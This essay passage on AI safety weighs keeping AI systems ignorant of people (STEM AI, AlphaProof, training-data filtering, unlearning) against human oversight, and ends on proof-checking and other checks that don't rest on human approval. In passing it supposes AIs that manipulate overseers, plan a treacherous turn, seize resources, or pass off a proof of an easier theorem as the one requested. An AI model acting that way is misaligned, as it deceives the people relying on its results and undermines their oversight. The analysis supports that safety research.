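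Tasks also carry information about the people who set them. The designer of a transit system needs to know how far passengers will walk to a station and when they go to work. Even an abstract puzzle reveals a little about what its inventor found interesting. In principle, a very capable AI could work out a lot about people from such clues.

Human oversight also gives an AI information about people. Garrabrant discussed this in 2021 with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. Shah thought that an AI's task mostly determines how much it learns about people, so an AI that does physics will learn much less than one that sells things. But if people judge the AI's reasoning as well as its results, it also learns about them from those judgements. Shah guessed that overseeing a physics AI's reasoning might multiply the information it receives about people by ten, while overseeing a sales AI's reasoning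 might add only 1%.

If developers check only an AI's results, it may develop strange ways of reasoning that nobody understands. But checking its reasoning too teaches it what its overseers notice and approve of.

By then Garrabrant had a different main reason for wanting to avoid human models. He thought researchers might eventually be able to look inside an AI and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people. He was much less hopeful that they could tell honest thinking about people from manipulative thinking. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

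Shah agreed that among AIs only somewhat more capable than humans, a physics AI would be safer, since an AI that knows little about people would have trouble planning a treacherous turn. Among vastly more capable systems, he was more afraid of those that knew little about people. An AI with its own goals might want more resources, discover that people were in the way, and learn about them very quickly, without ever having been taught to care about them. Garrabrant didn't want to rely on such systems forever either. He gave the plan a small but real chance of working, while Shah thought the usual approach, with human oversight, was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

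### Did science need people?

All these plans needed technical ability that an AI could acquire without modeling people, and they would have been much easier to carry out if that ability had come first. Suppose an AI trained only on science would reach a given level of ability in 2030, while one trained on everything would reach it in 2026. A careful laboratory could still build the safer system in 2030, but the other kind would have existed for four years. Hubinger made a similar point when he wrote that the cost of STEM AI would depend on how hard science was for machine learning compared with fields such as language.

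Some scientific systems did meet the requirement. AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from sequences and from structures biologists had already worked out. AI weather models learn from records of past weather. Neither needs a theory of mind, and Shah cited AlphaFold as an example of what an AI can do without one.

The closest thing to STEM AI in mathematics is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. Its central model has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. The team first trained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. It then learned by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements while Lean checked every step. With help from a geometry program,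 it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, though it needed days of computing.

AlphaProof probably learned very little about people, although they wrote its training text, and programmers often leave comments for each other in their code. It could find proofs without learning more because it relied on a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, which had learned much more about people from their writing. Few mathematical problems were available in the formal language Lean, so Hubert and colleagues used Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal ones.

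General models then overtook it, earning gold-medal scores in 2025 and producing research results the next year. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* reports that the unit distance conjecture was disproved by a general-purpose reasoning model not trained specifically for mathematics. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* also describes it as a large language model trained for general reasoning.

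This doesn't prove that research mathematics requires a model of people. Companies want one product that can do many jobs, so they have had little reason to spend as much on a system that can only do mathematics. But Shah had predicted that it would be much easier for an AI to learn general reasoning from people than to discover it by something like evolution. The laboratories took the easier route, so the systems that are best at mathematics can also write a persuasive letter.

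### Filtering people out of the data

A laboratory might try to keep the benefits of general training and remove only the knowledge it considers dangerous. Recent experiments show that this can work well for some subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed documents related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did much worse on questions about this subject, with no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood.

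In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to make models ignorant of medicine without harming their knowledge of biology. They removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did little better than chance on medical exams but about as well on biology as it would have without the filtering. Ordinary training could have produced a model equally good at predicting medical text with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing. This gap grew with model size, so the method may work even better on the biggest systems.

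If filtering can separate medicine from biology, it might also separate knowledge of people from knowledge of physics, though this may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has been less reliable against general tendencies, such as producing abusive language. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) likewise treats dangerous knowledge and abusive language as separate problems, because models represent them differently. Understanding people doesn't fit exactly into either category, but it resembles a general tendency in that evidence about what people think and want is spread through nearly everything they write.

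A filter would also miss some of the text about what people think or want. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. If a fifth of a 500-billion-token collection were about what people think or want, a filter that caught 99% of that text would still leave a billion tokens. But models need far more text than children do to learn about false beliefs, so losing 99% of it might badly damage that ability. Neither filtering experiment tested this.

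Removing the knowledge after training looks harder still. *GONE* (2026) reports that everyday associations between concepts were much harder to remove from a model than specific facts. The method that removed these associations most thoroughly seemed to leave the model unable to answer any questions about concepts, though the paper's own method did better.

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for parameters that matter for theory of mind but not for language in general. Changing as few as 0.001% of a model's parameters made it much worse at stories like the one about the popcorn bag. But most of the models also did worse on a test of general knowledge and had more trouble repeating a sequence of words. The parameters seem to help a model keep track of where words are in a text, so damaging them harms more than its ability to follow Sam's beliefs. This fits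 the finding that a Qwen model solves false-belief stories with general machinery. If theory of mind depends on abilities that a model needs for other work, nobody can remove it without harming that work too.

It is also hard to keep an AI ignorant once people start using it. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Similarly, an AI that had never read about human psychology could look it up if it had web access, and could learn about its users from their messages.

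Developers currently filter training data for reasons other than keeping AI ignorant of people. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content, duplicates and sensitive personal data. A filter like this can delete someone's phone number but leave their account of a quarrel with a neighbour, from which a model can learn much more about people.

### Checks that don't rest on approval

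Narrow scientific systems remain a practical way to avoid human models. A company that wants new proteins can use a model trained only on proteins, which won't flatter the chemists who use it. Much of that protection disappears if the company uses a chatbot to control the protein model. Shah was sceptical of the larger plan but still favoured pushing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

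Independent audits don't require an ignorant AI, provided that the check doesn't depend on what people find convincing. Suppose that only 1% of the proofs an AI submits are right, and that a proof checker accepts every right proof and one in a million wrong ones. The chance that an accepted proof is right is then

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times 0.000001}\approx 99.99\%.$$

The calculation that checks a proof doesn't use mathematicians' opinions of it, so it makes no difference how well the AI understands them. Williams reported that this is how independent mathematicians could confirm Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after he announced it, despite its enormous length.

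People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they wanted to prove. The system that translated problems for AlphaProof sometimes changed their meaning. This was harmless in training, where any valid statement was useful practice, but it would matter a great deal if someone relied on the result. An AI seeking approval could prove a slightly easier theorem and present it as the one requested. But reading one statement carefully is much less work than reading the whole proof.

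Most of what people want from AI can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof, but parts of it can still be checked independently. One reader of Kumar and Garrabrant's essay pointed out that transit is an unusually easy case, because a city can measure travel times and reliability without asking whether anybody likes the design. These measurements are good evidence as long as the developers haven't trained the AI to score well on them. They don't show whether passengers will feel safe on the platform at night. The city has to ask people about that, and an AI that can predict their answers will probably design better stations.
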